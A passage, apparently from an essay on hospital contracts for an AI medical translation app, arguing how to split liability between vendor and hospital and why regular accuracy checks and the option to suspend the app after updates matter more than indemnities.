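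The contract can divide the risk according to who controls it. The vendor could be liable for changing the model without notice, hiding known errors or failing to keep records. The hospital would be liable for using the app outside its permitted tasks. For ordinary mistranslations within those tasks, the vendor could pay up to a fixed amount, such as three times its annual fee, and carry insurance for it. The hospital should cover any losses above that amount so that patients don't have to work out whom to sue.

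An indemnity is also less important than weekly checks, because it pays only after the harm, and only if someone notices the error. A hospital with a strong indemnity but no weekly checks may never discover that it has a claim. A buyer that cannot negotiate both should give up the indemnity and keep the checks.

Some vendors will refuse the testing clauses as well. A company with thousands of customers is unlikely to keep an old model running for one hospital. Hospitals have more influence if they buy jointly. But as long as it still has interpreters to call, even a single hospital can stop using the app on the day of an update, without the vendor's permission, and return to interpreters until it has tested the new version.
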